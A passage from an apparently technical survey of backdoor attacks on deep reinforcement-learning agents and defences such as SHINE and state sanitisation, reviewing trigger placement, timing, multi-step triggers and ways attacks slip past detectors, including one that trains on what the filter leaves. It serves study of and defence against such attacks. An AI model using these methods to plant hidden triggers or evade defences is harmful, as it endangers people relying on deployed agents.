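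Yuan and colleagues tried to build this attack in Pong by following TrojDRL's method but letting the patch appear in different places at different time steps. Even after careful tuning, they could not plant the backdoor well. The moving trigger cut the agent's average score by 30.3% in the targeted version and by 1.2% in the untargeted one. They count both as failures and leave stronger attacks of this kind to future work.

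The targeted result is weak compared with the fixed patch, which took the Pong agent from 0.680 to −0.010, but it isn't negligible. If the agent with the moving trigger also started from 0.680, its share of points won fell from 84% to about 74%. A similar increase in failures would be serious for a car. It would also have been useful to test SHINE on this agent, but Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

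The experiment shows only that one team could not easily adapt one attack to one game. This is weak evidence about moving triggers in general, especially because the same team designed the defence. The team does not report how many positions it used, how much of the training data it altered, or how often the agent took the target action. The agent may have learned to respond to the patch in some positions but not others, or it may have responded weakly everywhere.

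A moving trigger is harder to implant with TrojDRL, plausibly because the method teaches through rewards, so the agent has to try out actions wherever the patch appears. If the attacker divides 20,000 altered states among 40 positions, each position gets only 500. An attacker who controls the training could alter more states, or could skip the rewards and train the network directly on the desired action, much as BackdooRL trains its victim to imitate a losing player.

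### Precedents in image classifiers

Attacks on image classifiers use this more direct kind of training, because the attacker can attach the wrong label to an image that contains the trigger. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) introduced triggers that vary in both location and pattern. In the simplest version, the attacker fills a small patch with random pixel values, places it at a random location and trains the classifier to give the target label. A second version trains a small network to generate the patches, and a third generates a different kind of patch for each target label.

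All three versions succeeded on nearly 100% of triggered images, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the versions that target every label scored 92% to 92.1% on clean images, compared with 92.4% for a classifier without a backdoor. The attacks also got past Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS, which examines individual neurons for signs of a backdoor. The results show that a network can learn a trigger in several places, which is enough to cause problems for a shared mask. However, Salem and colleagues used only four possible locations in their main experiments, so their results do not show that a network can learn a trigger that appears anywhere.

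Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, went further and gave every image its own trigger. A generator network g looks at an image x and produces a pattern g(x) for it. To stop the generator from producing the same pattern every time, they add a penalty to its training:

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

This becomes large when two different images, x and x′, receive nearly identical patterns. They also train the classifier on images that carry a pattern made for another image but keep their correct label, so the classifier learns to respond to a pattern only on the image it was made for.

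On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the target label 99.3% of the time when an image carried its own pattern. When an image carried another image's pattern, the classifier still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time. Neural Cleanse did not flag the classifier as backdoored, which Nguyen and Tran attribute to the lack of a single small pattern that works on every image. SHINE's shared mask also depends on such a pattern.

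The attack is harder to carry out against a working agent because the attacker must see each observation, compute a pattern for it and insert that pattern before the agent acts. This is feasible in an Atari emulator or with a compromised camera feed, but an attacker who can only leave an object beside a road cannot do it.

### A separate mask for each state

Yuan and colleagues propose fitting a separate mask to each suspicious state, instead of sharing one, in case someone does succeed in planting a moving trigger. Many different sets of pixels could preserve the action in a single state, so they would also make copies of the state with Gaussian noise (small random changes to the pixel values) added, and look for a mask that preserves the action in both the original and the copies. Each mask should then highlight the patch wherever it appears in that state, and the highlighted areas should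 share a pattern. During retraining, SHINE would slide this pattern across the whole frame and treat the state as triggered if it matched anywhere.

This repair loses the shared mask's ability to ignore the moving ball. In a single frame, a mask can pick out the ball and paddles as easily as the patch. The ball and paddles also look much the same from frame to frame while their positions change, so a search for a pattern that recurs in different places could return the ball. The patch should stand out in the steps where it caused the action, because it is enough to cause that action by itself. But the repair depends more than the original method on EDGE selecting the right steps.

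The sliding search has a similar weakness. A 3×3 pattern fits into an 84×84 frame in 6,724 positions, and each one could produce a false match in a clean frame. A plain grey square could easily match part of a wall or a scoreboard. Each false match removes a clean state from the set that SHINE uses to protect normal play.

Yuan and colleagues did not manage to make a moving trigger that worked, so they did not test the repair against one. The repair as they describe it would fail against a trigger that changes both its pattern and its position, because the highlighted areas would have nothing in common. Nguyen and Tran built triggers like this for classifiers, and BadRL, a 2024 attack on reinforcement-learning agents, already fits its pattern to each state.

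If the trigger has only a few positions, as in Salem and colleagues' experiments, a simpler remedy might work. The defender could group the suspicious steps and fit one shared mask to each group. The masks would still leave out the ball, provided that the groups matched the trigger's real positions.

This kind of movement isn't a problem in the adversarial-agent attacks that SHINE was tested against, because the opponent's behaviour always appears in the same entries of the observation.

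### Triggers on real robots

In a video game, the attacker has to do extra work to make a patch move. In a robot's camera image, the patch moves whenever the robot does and grows as the robot approaches it, so SHINE's assumption of a fixed shape and place would fail without any effort by the attacker.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, attacked the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with a printed paper patch laid on the floor. They trained the agent on patches from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so that it would respond to a family of patterns. They also varied the size, brightness and viewing angle of the patches, and trained the policy directly towards the attacker's chosen movement without altering rewards. On the real robot, the attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials, compared with 34.5% for TrojDRL. The success rate fell to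 43.4% when they trained with a single fixed pattern. Without the trigger, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, close to the 91.1% of a robot without a backdoor.

This shows that attackers can vary a trigger's appearance a good deal. It is weaker evidence that they can vary its location, because Huang and colleagues always pasted the patch into the same region near the bottom of the image during training. The real patch must have shifted in the camera's view as the robot drove, but the backdoor may have activated mainly when the patch passed through that region.

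The size of the patch would cause SHINE trouble anyway. It covers 16×16 pixels of an 84×84 image, or 3.6%, so it passes the 5% filter if it stays in one place. If it appears in two places that don't overlap, the shared mask has to cover 7.3% of the image, and SHINE discards the mask. TrojDRL's patch would need 40 non-overlapping positions to exceed the same limit.

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) also transferred a backdoor to real robots. Their attack, Daze, hides in the simulator where the victim trains an agent. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. This usually lowers the agent's reward, so the attacker doesn't have to change the rewards directly. One robot learned to cross an intersection safely, but accelerated and crashed when the trigger was in the scene. Here too the trigger's position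 in the image would have changed as the robot moved. In the Atari games, though, they used the usual fixed trigger, a 6×6 checkerboard in the top left corner.

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how a trigger's location affects an attack. They attacked agents that learn a model of their environment and use its predictions to choose actions. The trigger was a magenta sphere in a simulated scene. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, the agent never succeeded when the sphere was in the position used during training. They then moved the sphere by 2 cm in each of four directions. In one direction, the agent still never succeeded, but in the others the attack reduced the success rate by only 67% to 80%. The agent's actions were also further from the target action in all four cases. With ten episodes for each position, the exact percentages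 are uncertain, but the attack seems to tolerate small shifts and to weaken as they grow. This fits the difficulty Yuan and colleagues had in Pong, and suggests that an attacker has to vary a trigger's position during training to make it work in many places.

*TrojanWorld* also tests SHINE, adapted to this type of agent. The defence left the backdoor intact and reduced the clean return from 654 to 438. However, the defender had only clean episodes, so SHINE had no triggered failures to explain. The result is a reason not to use SHINE with only clean recordings, but it isn't evidence that the object itself defeats the defence.

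A trigger may not need a fixed appearance either. *FlowHijack* (2026) attacks robot models that combine camera images with written instructions, and its triggers include an upside-down cup and an open drawer. The cup can stand anywhere on the table and looks different from each side. These models are not the reinforcement-learning agents SHINE was built for, but a similar trigger would be hard for SHINE to handle, because an upside-down cup is neither a shared set of pixels nor a pattern that slides across the frame. None of these four attacks trains a reinforcement-learning agent on a trigger in many positions and then tests SHINE when it has triggered failures to learn from, so the question from the Pong experiment is still open.

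### Triggers made of blank or average pixels

An attacker can also leave the patch in one place and change its appearance, but changing its shape does not help much. Yuan and colleagues tried square blocks, crosses and equal signs in Pong, each in four sizes from 3×3 to 6×6. SHINE recovered all of them with fidelity of at least 0.959. The backdoored agents scored between −0.091 and 0.035 before retraining and between 0.548 and 0.818 afterwards.

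A black trigger is a more serious problem for SHINE, which removes a suspected trigger from an observation by setting its pixels to zero (black). SHINE may need to do this during retraining to produce a clean version of a triggered state. If the trigger is already black, setting its pixels to zero changes nothing, and the supposedly clean state still contains the trigger.

Yuan and colleagues' first answer is to fill the area with average pixel values from the recorded states. An attacker who expects this can make the trigger out of average values. Their second answer is to blur the average before using it as the fill. They tested the blurred fill against both kinds of trigger in Pong:

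| Trigger | Score after retraining, trigger present | Score after retraining, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-valued pixels | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Average-valued pixels | 0.727 | 0.732 |

These scores are almost the same as the 0.728 and 0.734 for the ordinary grey patch. They would be more convincing alongside the score before retraining, which would show how much damage these triggers did, and the score after retraining with the original black fill, which would show whether the repair was necessary.

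The black patch also seems to cause a problem earlier on, in the feature-level explanation. Masking sets a pixel to 0, and a black pixel is 0 already, so keeping it makes no difference to the agent's action. The elastic-net penalty should then push a black trigger out of the mask. Yuan and colleagues state that the explanation will find the trigger in these cases, but they give no fidelity scores for them. The fill could solve this problem too, if SHINE used it while learning the mask:

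s̃ = s ⊙ m + b ⊙ (1 − m)

where b is the blurred fill. Dropping a black pixel would then replace it with something visibly different, and the agent's reaction would reveal whether the pixel mattered. If Yuan and colleagues did this, their good results are easy to understand.

An attacker could respond by making a trigger out of the blurred average. But the defender has an advantage, because they can choose the fill after the attacker has fixed the pattern during training. If the defender picks the fill at random, or repeats the analysis with several fills, the attacker has no particular fill to copy.

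### Attacking the explanation itself

Finally, Yuan and colleagues raise the possibility of an attack on SHINE's explanation method. The nearest precedent they found is a 2020 attack by Huai and colleagues, which manipulates gradient-based explanations. These explanations measure how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the agent's choice. Neither of SHINE's two stages works this way, so the 2020 attack does not directly apply. An attacker would have to design a new attack on at least one stage and make it work together with the backdoor. Yuan and colleagues expect this to take considerable effort but did not try it.

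Some backdoors may evade explanation methods even when the attacker doesn't separately target those methods. Nguyen and Tran examined their classifiers with GradCam, a gradient-based tool that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction, and saw no trace of the trigger. Their result shows that a network can respond reliably to a trigger that a standard explanation tool fails to reveal, though it doesn't show that SHINE's mask would miss the trigger too.

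Salem and colleagues describe a more deliberate approach for defences that can take the form of a machine-learning model. The attacker includes the defence in the training of the trigger generator and penalises any trigger that it detects. This is possible in principle against SHINE, since both of its stages involve learned models. The main obstacle at present is computing time, because the attacker would have to repeat some version of SHINE's 12-hour search many times during training. A faster approximation might be enough, though, because misleading either stage would spoil SHINE's result. The step-level explanation is probably the easier target, since it learns from recorded episodes and the attacker decides when the trigger appears in them.

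## Choosing when the trigger appears

SHINE starts its search by ranking time steps, so an attacker can disrupt it by changing when the trigger appears, without changing what it looks like. If the trigger appears rarely, the defender has few examples to find among the agent's ordinary mistakes. The attacker can also spread the trigger over several steps so that no single observation explains the agent's action.

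Attackers choose which training steps to poison and when to start, and after deployment they choose when to show the trigger. The poisoning rate measures how often the trigger appears in training, and the presenting probability measures how often it appears after deployment. The two can differ greatly. TrojDRL altered as little as 0.025% of its training states, but after deployment its attacker shows the patch at consecutive steps until the agent fails. SHINE works from recordings made after deployment, so only the timing after deployment affects it directly.

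### SHINE and the frequency of the trigger

Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE in Pong with three presenting probabilities. They list these as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the text but label the highest one 0.4 in the results figure. The retrained agent's score changed little across the range. They introduce this as a test of "poison rates", but they varied how often the trigger appeared.

The lowest value matters most here, and 0.1 is not very low. At that probability, an episode of 100 steps contains ten triggered steps on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 38,000, so practically every failed episode of that length would contain the trigger.

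A rarer trigger could spoil SHINE's averaging step. Suppose the trigger is the usual grey patch of brightness 128 on a black background, and a share p of the steps that SHINE selects contain it. Averaging the selected steps gives a patch of brightness 128p. At each pixel of the patch, this recovered trigger differs from a triggered state by 128(1 − p) and from a clean state by 128p. If fewer than half of the selected steps contain the trigger, the recovered trigger will therefore be closer to clean states than to triggered ones.

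Ordinary failures can easily push the share that low. The backdoored Pong agent lost about 16% of its points even when no trigger was present. If an attacker uses the trigger in one point out of 100, and the agent always loses that point, only about 6% of the lost points contain the trigger. Triggered losses outnumber ordinary ones only when the attacker uses the trigger in more than about one point in seven. Triggered failures are much harder to hide when the agent rarely fails otherwise. The StarCraft team trained with QMIX won 99.6% of its battles without the trigger, so a single triggered defeat in 100 battles would account for about 70% of its defeats.

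At the other extreme, Yuan and colleagues showed the trigger at every step. The retrained Pong agent scored 0.805 with the trigger and 0.705 without it, compared with 0.728 and 0.734 in the main test. The retrained Breakout agent scored 30.26 with the trigger and 20.38 without it, compared with 28.63 and 25.35. Its clean score was below the 22.33 it had scored before retraining. SHINE had no clean states to learn from, so it simulated them by masking out the recovered trigger, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower clean scores to errors in this approximation. Attackers have little reason to choose this timing, though, because an owner would soon withdraw an agent that failed constantly.

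Random appearance is also only one possible pattern. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for agents that help run mobile networks, defines its test attacks partly by their timing. In one attack, the trigger is present for a whole episode, and in another for an unbroken run of steps. A third, a version of BadRL, poisons only the steps where the choice of action matters most.

### BadRL: a few valuable moments

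Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2024), start from the observation that most steps are not worth attacking. At the start of a Breakout game, for instance, a wrong move may make no difference to the result. They measure what an attack on a state s would achieve by its attack value:

VA(s) = Q\*(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, a†)

Here a\* is the best action, a† is the attacker's target action, and Q\* is the expected return after an action if the agent plays perfectly from then on. In a Pong rally worth one point, the agent can correct a wrong move while the ball is travelling away, so both actions have almost the same expected return and the attack value is near 0. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, the best action may win the point and the target action may lose it, which gives an attack value of 1 − (−1) = 2.

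The attacker estimates Q\* in a simulator and poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest seen so far. Cui and colleagues apply this rule in training and after deployment. They compared BadRL with TrojDRL in four Atari games, with a poisoning rate of 0.003% in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in the other two. In the table, clean performance is the score without the trigger as a percentage of a normally trained agent's score, and the last column gives the share of steps on which the attacker showed the trigger after deployment.

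| Game | Attack | Clean performance | Attack success rate | Drop in score | Steps with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | BadRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.69% |
| Pong | TrojDRL | 98.7% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 12.47% |
| Breakout | BadRL | 100% | 100% | 84.9% | 0.47% |
| Breakout | TrojDRL | 94.9% | 26.8% | 3.1% | 1.04% |
| Qbert | BadRL | 93.9% | 100% | 75.9% | 0.99% |
| Qbert | TrojDRL | 78.0% | 35.3% | 5.4% | 2.02% |
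| Space Invaders | BadRL | 99.2% | 100% | 76.1% | 4.90% |
| Space Invaders | TrojDRL | 95.5% | 15.9% | 32.6% | 8.62% |

TrojDRL's poor results in three of the games probably reflect the tiny poisoning rate, since it had reached 99% to 100% attack success at a rate of 0.025%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that BadRL needs little poisoning.

Timing explains only part of this efficiency. Cui and colleagues also tune the trigger's pattern so that triggered examples change the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as clean ones. Ordinary training should then reinforce the backdoor instead of erasing it. When they replaced this tuning with a simpler method, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.43% in Breakout but stayed at 100% in Pong and Qbert.

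They describe the pattern as specific to each state, which would be a serious problem for SHINE's shared mask. However, their published algorithm takes one pattern as input and adds it to every state it selects. If the pattern is the same each time, the mask can still isolate it.

BadRL's timing could help or hinder SHINE. In Breakout, the trigger appears on about one step in 213, roughly a twentieth of the lowest rate in Yuan and colleagues' test. Their Breakout games lasted at most 2,000 steps, and at BadRL's rate a game of that length would contain about nine triggered steps. If SHINE selected exactly those nine, it would recover the patch intact. If it selected 30 steps, fewer than a third could contain the patch, too few for the averaging to work. The defender has to decide how many steps to select without knowing how many the attacker used.

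An attack does the most damage at the steps that decide the game, and step-level explanations are meant to find those steps. An attacker who times the trigger for them may therefore make it easier to locate. Random timing, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests, puts many triggers at steps that don't affect the outcome.

Cui and colleagues tested BadRL against two defences. Neural Cleanse failed to locate the trigger, and state sanitisation, which filters unusual variation out of each observation, didn't stop the trigger from working. But the researchers did not use either defence to tune the attack. They limited the number of poisoned steps to save effort and to make the attack harder to notice when inspecting the observations, but this general aim of avoiding notice doesn't make BadRL an adaptive attack.

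### TooBadRL and SpecDRL: timing the poisoning

*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also optimises timing, but it does so by choosing when to begin poisoning the training. The attacker first lets the agent learn its task undisturbed and measures its clean return at regular intervals. Poisoning begins when a Wilcoxon signed-rank test finds no significant improvement between the latest few measurements and the few before them.

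Delaying the poisoning protects the agent's performance when the trigger is absent. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, poisoning from the start kept clean performance near zero throughout training. Waiting until 40% to 50% of training had passed came close to the best results in most of the tasks Li and colleagues tried, so the test is mainly useful because the attacker doesn't have to guess when to start. Neither the delay nor the test determines when the trigger appears after deployment.

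Li and colleagues also optimise where the trigger goes and what value it has. Their agents receive short lists of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, and the trigger overwrites one measurement. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to find the measurement that most influences the agent's actions. They then search for the trigger value that makes the target action most likely.

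The TooBadRL paper tests its attack on nine control tasks with three training algorithms. With the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the attack success rate ranged from 86.6% to 100%, and clean performance from 79.1% to 100% on a scale where 100% is the best return observed. Attack success was lower with another algorithm, A2C, ranging from 53.7% to 74.3%. TooBadRL has no fixed poisoning rate, because it poisons more often when the agent is learning the backdoor slowly and less often when normal performance suffers. The paper's introduction gives higher attack success rates for some tasks, including 0.9994 for Acrobot, but these are combined scores for attack success and clean performance. The main results give 94.8% attack success for Acrobot with PPO.

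Li and colleagues ran BadRL on the same tasks, and its attack success rate with PPO ranged from 68% to 97%. Cui and colleagues' perfect scores in Atari games evidently do not carry over to every kind of agent.

Li and colleagues also tested TooBadRL against Neural Cleanse and state sanitisation in four tasks. Neural Cleanse found no triggers, and sanitisation lowered the combined score by between 1.1% and 5.8%. The first result is weak evidence because three of the four tasks have continuous actions, such as how much force to apply to a joint. Neural Cleanse needs separate labels, so Yuan and colleagues treat it as inapplicable to such tasks. Li and colleagues built TooBadRL for strength, tuning its trigger to the agent's policy without using either defence.

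The attack's choice of measurement might still make the trigger harder for SHINE to detect. The agent also relies on the most influential measurement in normal play, so a mask that keeps it would not be evidence of a backdoor. In Acrobot, the agent receives six measurements, so a trigger in one of them covers 17% of the observation, and SHINE would discard it under its example limit of 5%. A defender could raise the limit, but would lose most of the protection it gives against false alarms.

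SpecDRL, the attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), chooses individual training steps by their value, much as BadRL does. It uses two measures. One is the return from a step onward, G_t. The other is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the return the agent expected in state s and the return it expects after receiving the reward r and reaching the next state s′. If the agent expected a return of 0.5 and then lost the point, ending the episode, the error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. A large error means the step changed the return the agent expects, and poisoning such a step should affect learning more than poisoning a routine one.

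SpecDRL also adjusts the poisoned rewards to keep the agent's value estimates consistent, and places the trigger along the input directions to which the agent is least sensitive. Across 12 Atari games, its attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time and kept clean performance intact. The timing of the trigger makes the poisoning efficient, so it would matter to someone inspecting the training data. A defender who receives only the finished policy and deployment recordings would not see this timing.

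### Triggers spread over several steps

The attacks described so far put the whole trigger into each observation they alter. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead hid a trigger in the changes between observations. Their agent assigned incoming jobs to ten machines in a cloud-computing system. The trigger was a set of limits on how much certain quantities in the job stream rose or fell over four to six steps, and a malicious customer could satisfy these limits by sending a suitable series of requests. The agent had a recurrent network, so it could remember earlier jobs and recognise the completed pattern.

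During training, once the pattern was complete, they replaced each reward r with 1 − r for the next three to seven steps, so the agent learned to make bad assignments for that long and then return to normal. They tested four such triggers. On average, performance fell after 97.5% of trigger appearances, and clean performance was 97.8% of a normal agent's. The 97.5% figure is not directly comparable with success rates that measure how often an agent takes one chosen action in triggered states. They capped the poisoning rate but did not give its value. They tested no defences, but argue that the attack is hard to detect because methods such as Neural Cleanse and STRIP examine inputs one at a time.

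That argument is reasonable for those methods, but a sequence can still stand out to a detector that compares steps. One of the triggers requires a rise of between 90 and 100 from one job to the next. If this refers to job length, as it seems to, the simulated lengths averaged 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and a rise of that size would occur in roughly one pair of consecutive jobs in 1,900. The attacker needs the sequence to be rare so that normal traffic doesn't activate the backdoor by accident, but a defender can look for rare sequences.

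*A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) extended the idea to teams in StarCraft by planting the backdoor in one of eight cooperating soldiers. The attacker controls an enemy soldier and moves it west, east, west and east again at set distances from the backdoored one. For the next 20 steps, the backdoored soldier leaves the fight but stays within sight of its teammates, which draws some of them out of position.

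They poisoned 5% of training episodes. For teams trained with VDN, an algorithm related to QMIX, the trigger cut the win rate by 91.6%, from 95.6% to about 8%. Without the trigger, the win rate fell by 3.7%. The corresponding drops for QMIX were 90.7% and 3.9%. They again tested no defences.

Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, filled part of that gap. They improved the attack, poisoned between 2% and 5% of episodes, and tried it on three StarCraft maps. With the trigger, teams trained with VDN or QMIX won at most 4.6% of battles, while teams trained with MAPPO won between 13% and 18%. Without it, the backdoored teams won at least 90.8%. Fang and colleagues also tested the attack against BIRD and two methods from image classification that look for poisoned examples in the network's internal activity. One of these, activation clustering, is the kind of grouping that Kiourti and colleagues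 had tried on TrojDRL, and it could not separate 950 poisoned examples from 28,000 clean ones. Fang and colleagues argue that anomaly detectors can easily notice a trigger followed at once by a strange action. BLAST's design responds to this general weakness of earlier attacks, but they did not tune it to any of the three defences.

SHINE can handle some triggers that last for several steps. It recovered BackdooRL's triggers well, but those triggers were an opponent standing still, which looks much the same at each step, so each observation contains useful evidence. In the temporal-pattern attack, a single job size reveals nothing. Once the pattern is complete, the agent misbehaves in response to something that is only in its memory, so a mask over the observations at those later steps cannot contain the trigger. Tests published in 2026 found SHINE weak against sequential triggers.

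Even if SHINE selected the right steps, its averaging could fail on more complicated sequences. One of the 2022 triggers allows the second change to be either a rise of 8 to 10 or a fall of about 17 to 20. If both versions are equally common, the average is a fall of about 5, which satisfies neither condition. That trigger succeeded about 98% of the time, only slightly less often than a similar one without the alternative, which succeeded 99% of the time.

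*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* describes triggers made from the paths of several vehicles, tested on five driving agents that learned from recorded data. The training includes paths that closely resemble the trigger but must not activate the backdoor. A defender who recovers a slightly wrong version of the trigger and retrains the agent on it may therefore be correcting behaviour that was already normal.

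### Timing an attack against SHINE

None of these attacks uses a defence to choose its timing. An attacker targeting SHINE could run EDGE on recordings of their own triggered games, note which triggered steps it ranks low, and show the trigger only in similar situations after deployment. This would not require any retraining. In Pong, the trigger would usually appear early in a rally.

The agent's short memory limits this strategy. A Pong agent that receives only the last four frames should return to normal play within a few steps after the patch disappears, and will often have time to recover. The attacker therefore has to show the patch late, close to the steps that EDGE ranks highest, to be confident of winning the point.

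A recurrent agent removes that limit because it can keep misbehaving long after the trigger has gone, so the attacker can separate the trigger from the loss. The defender could reset the network's memory at a suspicious step and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. If it doesn't, the cause probably lies earlier in the episode, and the defender can extend the mask to cover the preceding steps. This would take more computing time, since a window of 20 steps has 20 times as many entries to mask as a single step. It would also work only if the window included the whole trigger.

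## State sanitisation and a trigger built to survive it

SHINE works from recorded failures, so the backdoor has to succeed at least once before the defender can start. State sanitisation can protect an agent from its first step, because it filters every observation before the agent sees it. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for users who download a policy and lack the resources to retrain it. They proved that a filtered agent's return stays close to the best possible even with a trigger present, as long as the trigger meets certain conditions. The defender doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like but needs a clean environment. For a self-driving car, Bharti and colleagues suggest a few days of test driving in an enclosed facility.

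### How the filter works

An Atari observation has 28,224 pixel values, but in normal play they do not vary independently. Some pixels never change, and the pixels of a paddle change together. The defender identifies the kinds of variation that occur in clean play and filters out everything else.

To build the filter, the defender runs the suspect policy for n clean episodes and takes one state from each, which gives n independent samples. Each state is a list of D numbers. The theory assumes that the states average to zero; in practice, the defender can subtract the average first. The defender then computes the covariance matrix

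Cov = (s₁s₁ᵀ + s₂s₂ᵀ + … + s_n s_nᵀ) / n

and finds its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, u_D. These are perpendicular directions in the space of observations, and the eigenvalue λ_i measures how much the clean states vary along u_i. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the collected states gives the same directions. The defender keeps the d directions with the largest eigenvalues, which together form the "safe subspace", and projects each new observation onto them:

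Proj(s) = (u₁ · s)u₁ + (u₂ · s)u₂ + … + (u_d · s)u_d

The agent receives Proj(s) in place of s.

Suppose an observation has three numbers, and clean states always have the form (x, y, 0). The third number never varies in clean states, so its direction has an eigenvalue of 0. The defender discards that direction, and the filter turns (x, y, z) into (x, y, 0). If a trigger adds (0, 0, 1) to the clean state (2, 1, 0), the observation becomes (2, 1, 1), and the filter restores (2, 1, 0). If the trigger adds (0.3, 0, 1) instead, the observation becomes (2.3, 1, 1), and the filter returns (2.3, 1, 0). The filter removes the 1 but leaves the 0.3, because the first number also varies in clean play.

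### The guarantee and its conditions

The theorem allows the attacker to change the trigger at every step and base it on everything that has happened so far. But the trigger must lie entirely in the discarded directions, like (0, 0, 1) in the example, and the average size of the triggered observations must be at most some bound B.

The policy must also be optimal in the clean environment and L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an observation by a small distance changes the action probabilities by at most L times that distance. The clean states must not vary too much in the discarded directions, and extreme values must be rare. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

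Let V\* be the best expected return in the clean environment and V_f the return of the filtered agent with the trigger present. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

V\* − V_f ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

if the number of clean states satisfies

n ≥ c · d B² L² K⁴ ‖Cov‖² (D + log(2/δ)) / (g² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

Here c is a constant, K describes how common extreme states are, ‖Cov‖ is the largest eigenvalue, and g is the gap between λ_d and λ_{d+1}. The first term in the bound on lost return comes from discarding some genuine variation, and collecting more data does not reduce it. The second, ε, comes from estimating the directions from a limited sample.

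Neither term measures how much of the trigger gets through the filter. Projection is linear, so for a trigger f,

Proj(s + f) = Proj(s) + Proj(f)

and Proj(f) is zero if f lies entirely in the discarded directions. With the exact safe subspace, the agent then receives the same input whether the trigger is present or not. The defence against the trigger rests on this one step, and most of the proof deals with the two side costs.

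The bound is too loose to predict results in Atari games. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible discounted return is 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the first term exceeds the largest possible loss unless L times the square root is below 0.01. In the condition on n, dividing by (1 − γ)⁴ multiplies the number of clean states required by 100 million. For D = 28,224 and ε = 1, the requirement is about 2.8 trillion before counting the other factors, whereas Bharti and colleagues used tens of thousands in their Atari experiments. Although the theorem explains why the filter can work, the evidence for its effectiveness comes from the experiments.

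### The original tests

They tested the filter on two games. In Boxing, the agent received four successive readings of eight bytes from the emulator's memory, or 32 numbers in total. The trigger set an unused byte, which was always zero in clean play, to its maximum of 255. The backdoored agent then walked up to its opponent and took punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the agent saw the usual stack of four frames. The trigger was a 6×6 square at the top left, which made the agent stop moving and quickly lose its lives.

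In both games, the filtered agent recovered its clean performance with the trigger present once the defender had enough clean states, at most 24 in Boxing and at most 36,864 in Breakout. Each point in these results averages four trials of five episodes, a small sample but enough to show an effect this large. The Boxing trigger is the easiest possible case for the filter, because a byte that never changes in clean play lies entirely in the directions the filter discards.

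The defender also has to choose d. If it is too small, the filter removes things the agent needs to see, and if it is too large, the filter lets more of the trigger through. Bharti and colleagues found that performance fell in both cases. They kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰, which left 24 of the 32 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 of the 28,224 in Breakout. The eigenvalues dropped sharply just after these cutoffs, so a defender can find a sensible d without knowing the trigger. But the Breakout filter still keeps about 71% of all directions, which leaves an attacker many from which to build a trigger.

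### Cost, and a comparison with SHINE

The decomposition time grows with the cube of D, and the time to filter each observation grows with its square. Doubling the height and width of the frames makes D four times as large, so the decomposition takes 64 times as long and each filtering step takes 16 times as long. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, reported that sanitisation in Breakout took several days, longer than training the agent. This is a drawback for a method meant for users who lack the resources to retrain. The decomposition may not account for most of that time, since a modern workstation should finish one of this size in hours at most. Collecting one state from each of tens of thousands of episodes could easily take longer. Bharti and colleagues found that sanitisation also worked with about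 twice as many states that did not have to be independent, which would shorten the collection.

Yuan and colleagues compared sanitisation with SHINE in Breakout. They used the same backdoored agent for both defences and gave the sanitising defender a clean environment. They ran the published sanitisation code with several thresholds and reported the best result. With the trigger present, the agent averaged 28.63 points over 1,000 games with SHINE and 2.5 with sanitisation. These scores are lower than those in the original Breakout tests, partly because each game was limited to 2,000 steps.

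The score of 2.5 is surprisingly low. The same agent scored 16.40 with the trigger present and no defence, so a filter that only failed to remove the trigger should have left the score near that level. The filter probably damaged the rest of the picture so badly that the agent could no longer play. Yuan and colleagues do not report the filtered agent's score without the trigger, which would have confirmed this. The result shows that sanitisation can go badly wrong on an agent the filter's designers did not choose, but it is weak evidence about whether the filter removes triggers.

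Sanitisation is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it leaves the policy unchanged, so even a perfect filter could only be expected to restore the agent's clean score of 22.33.

### Training the agent on the remnant

An attacker can exploit a remnant like the 0.3 left over in the three-number example, as Rathbun, Oprea and Amato did in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker runs the published sanitisation procedure in advance, looks at what it leaves of a trigger, and trains the agent to respond to that. After deployment, the attacker shows the original trigger, and the defender's filter converts it into the pattern that activates the backdoor.

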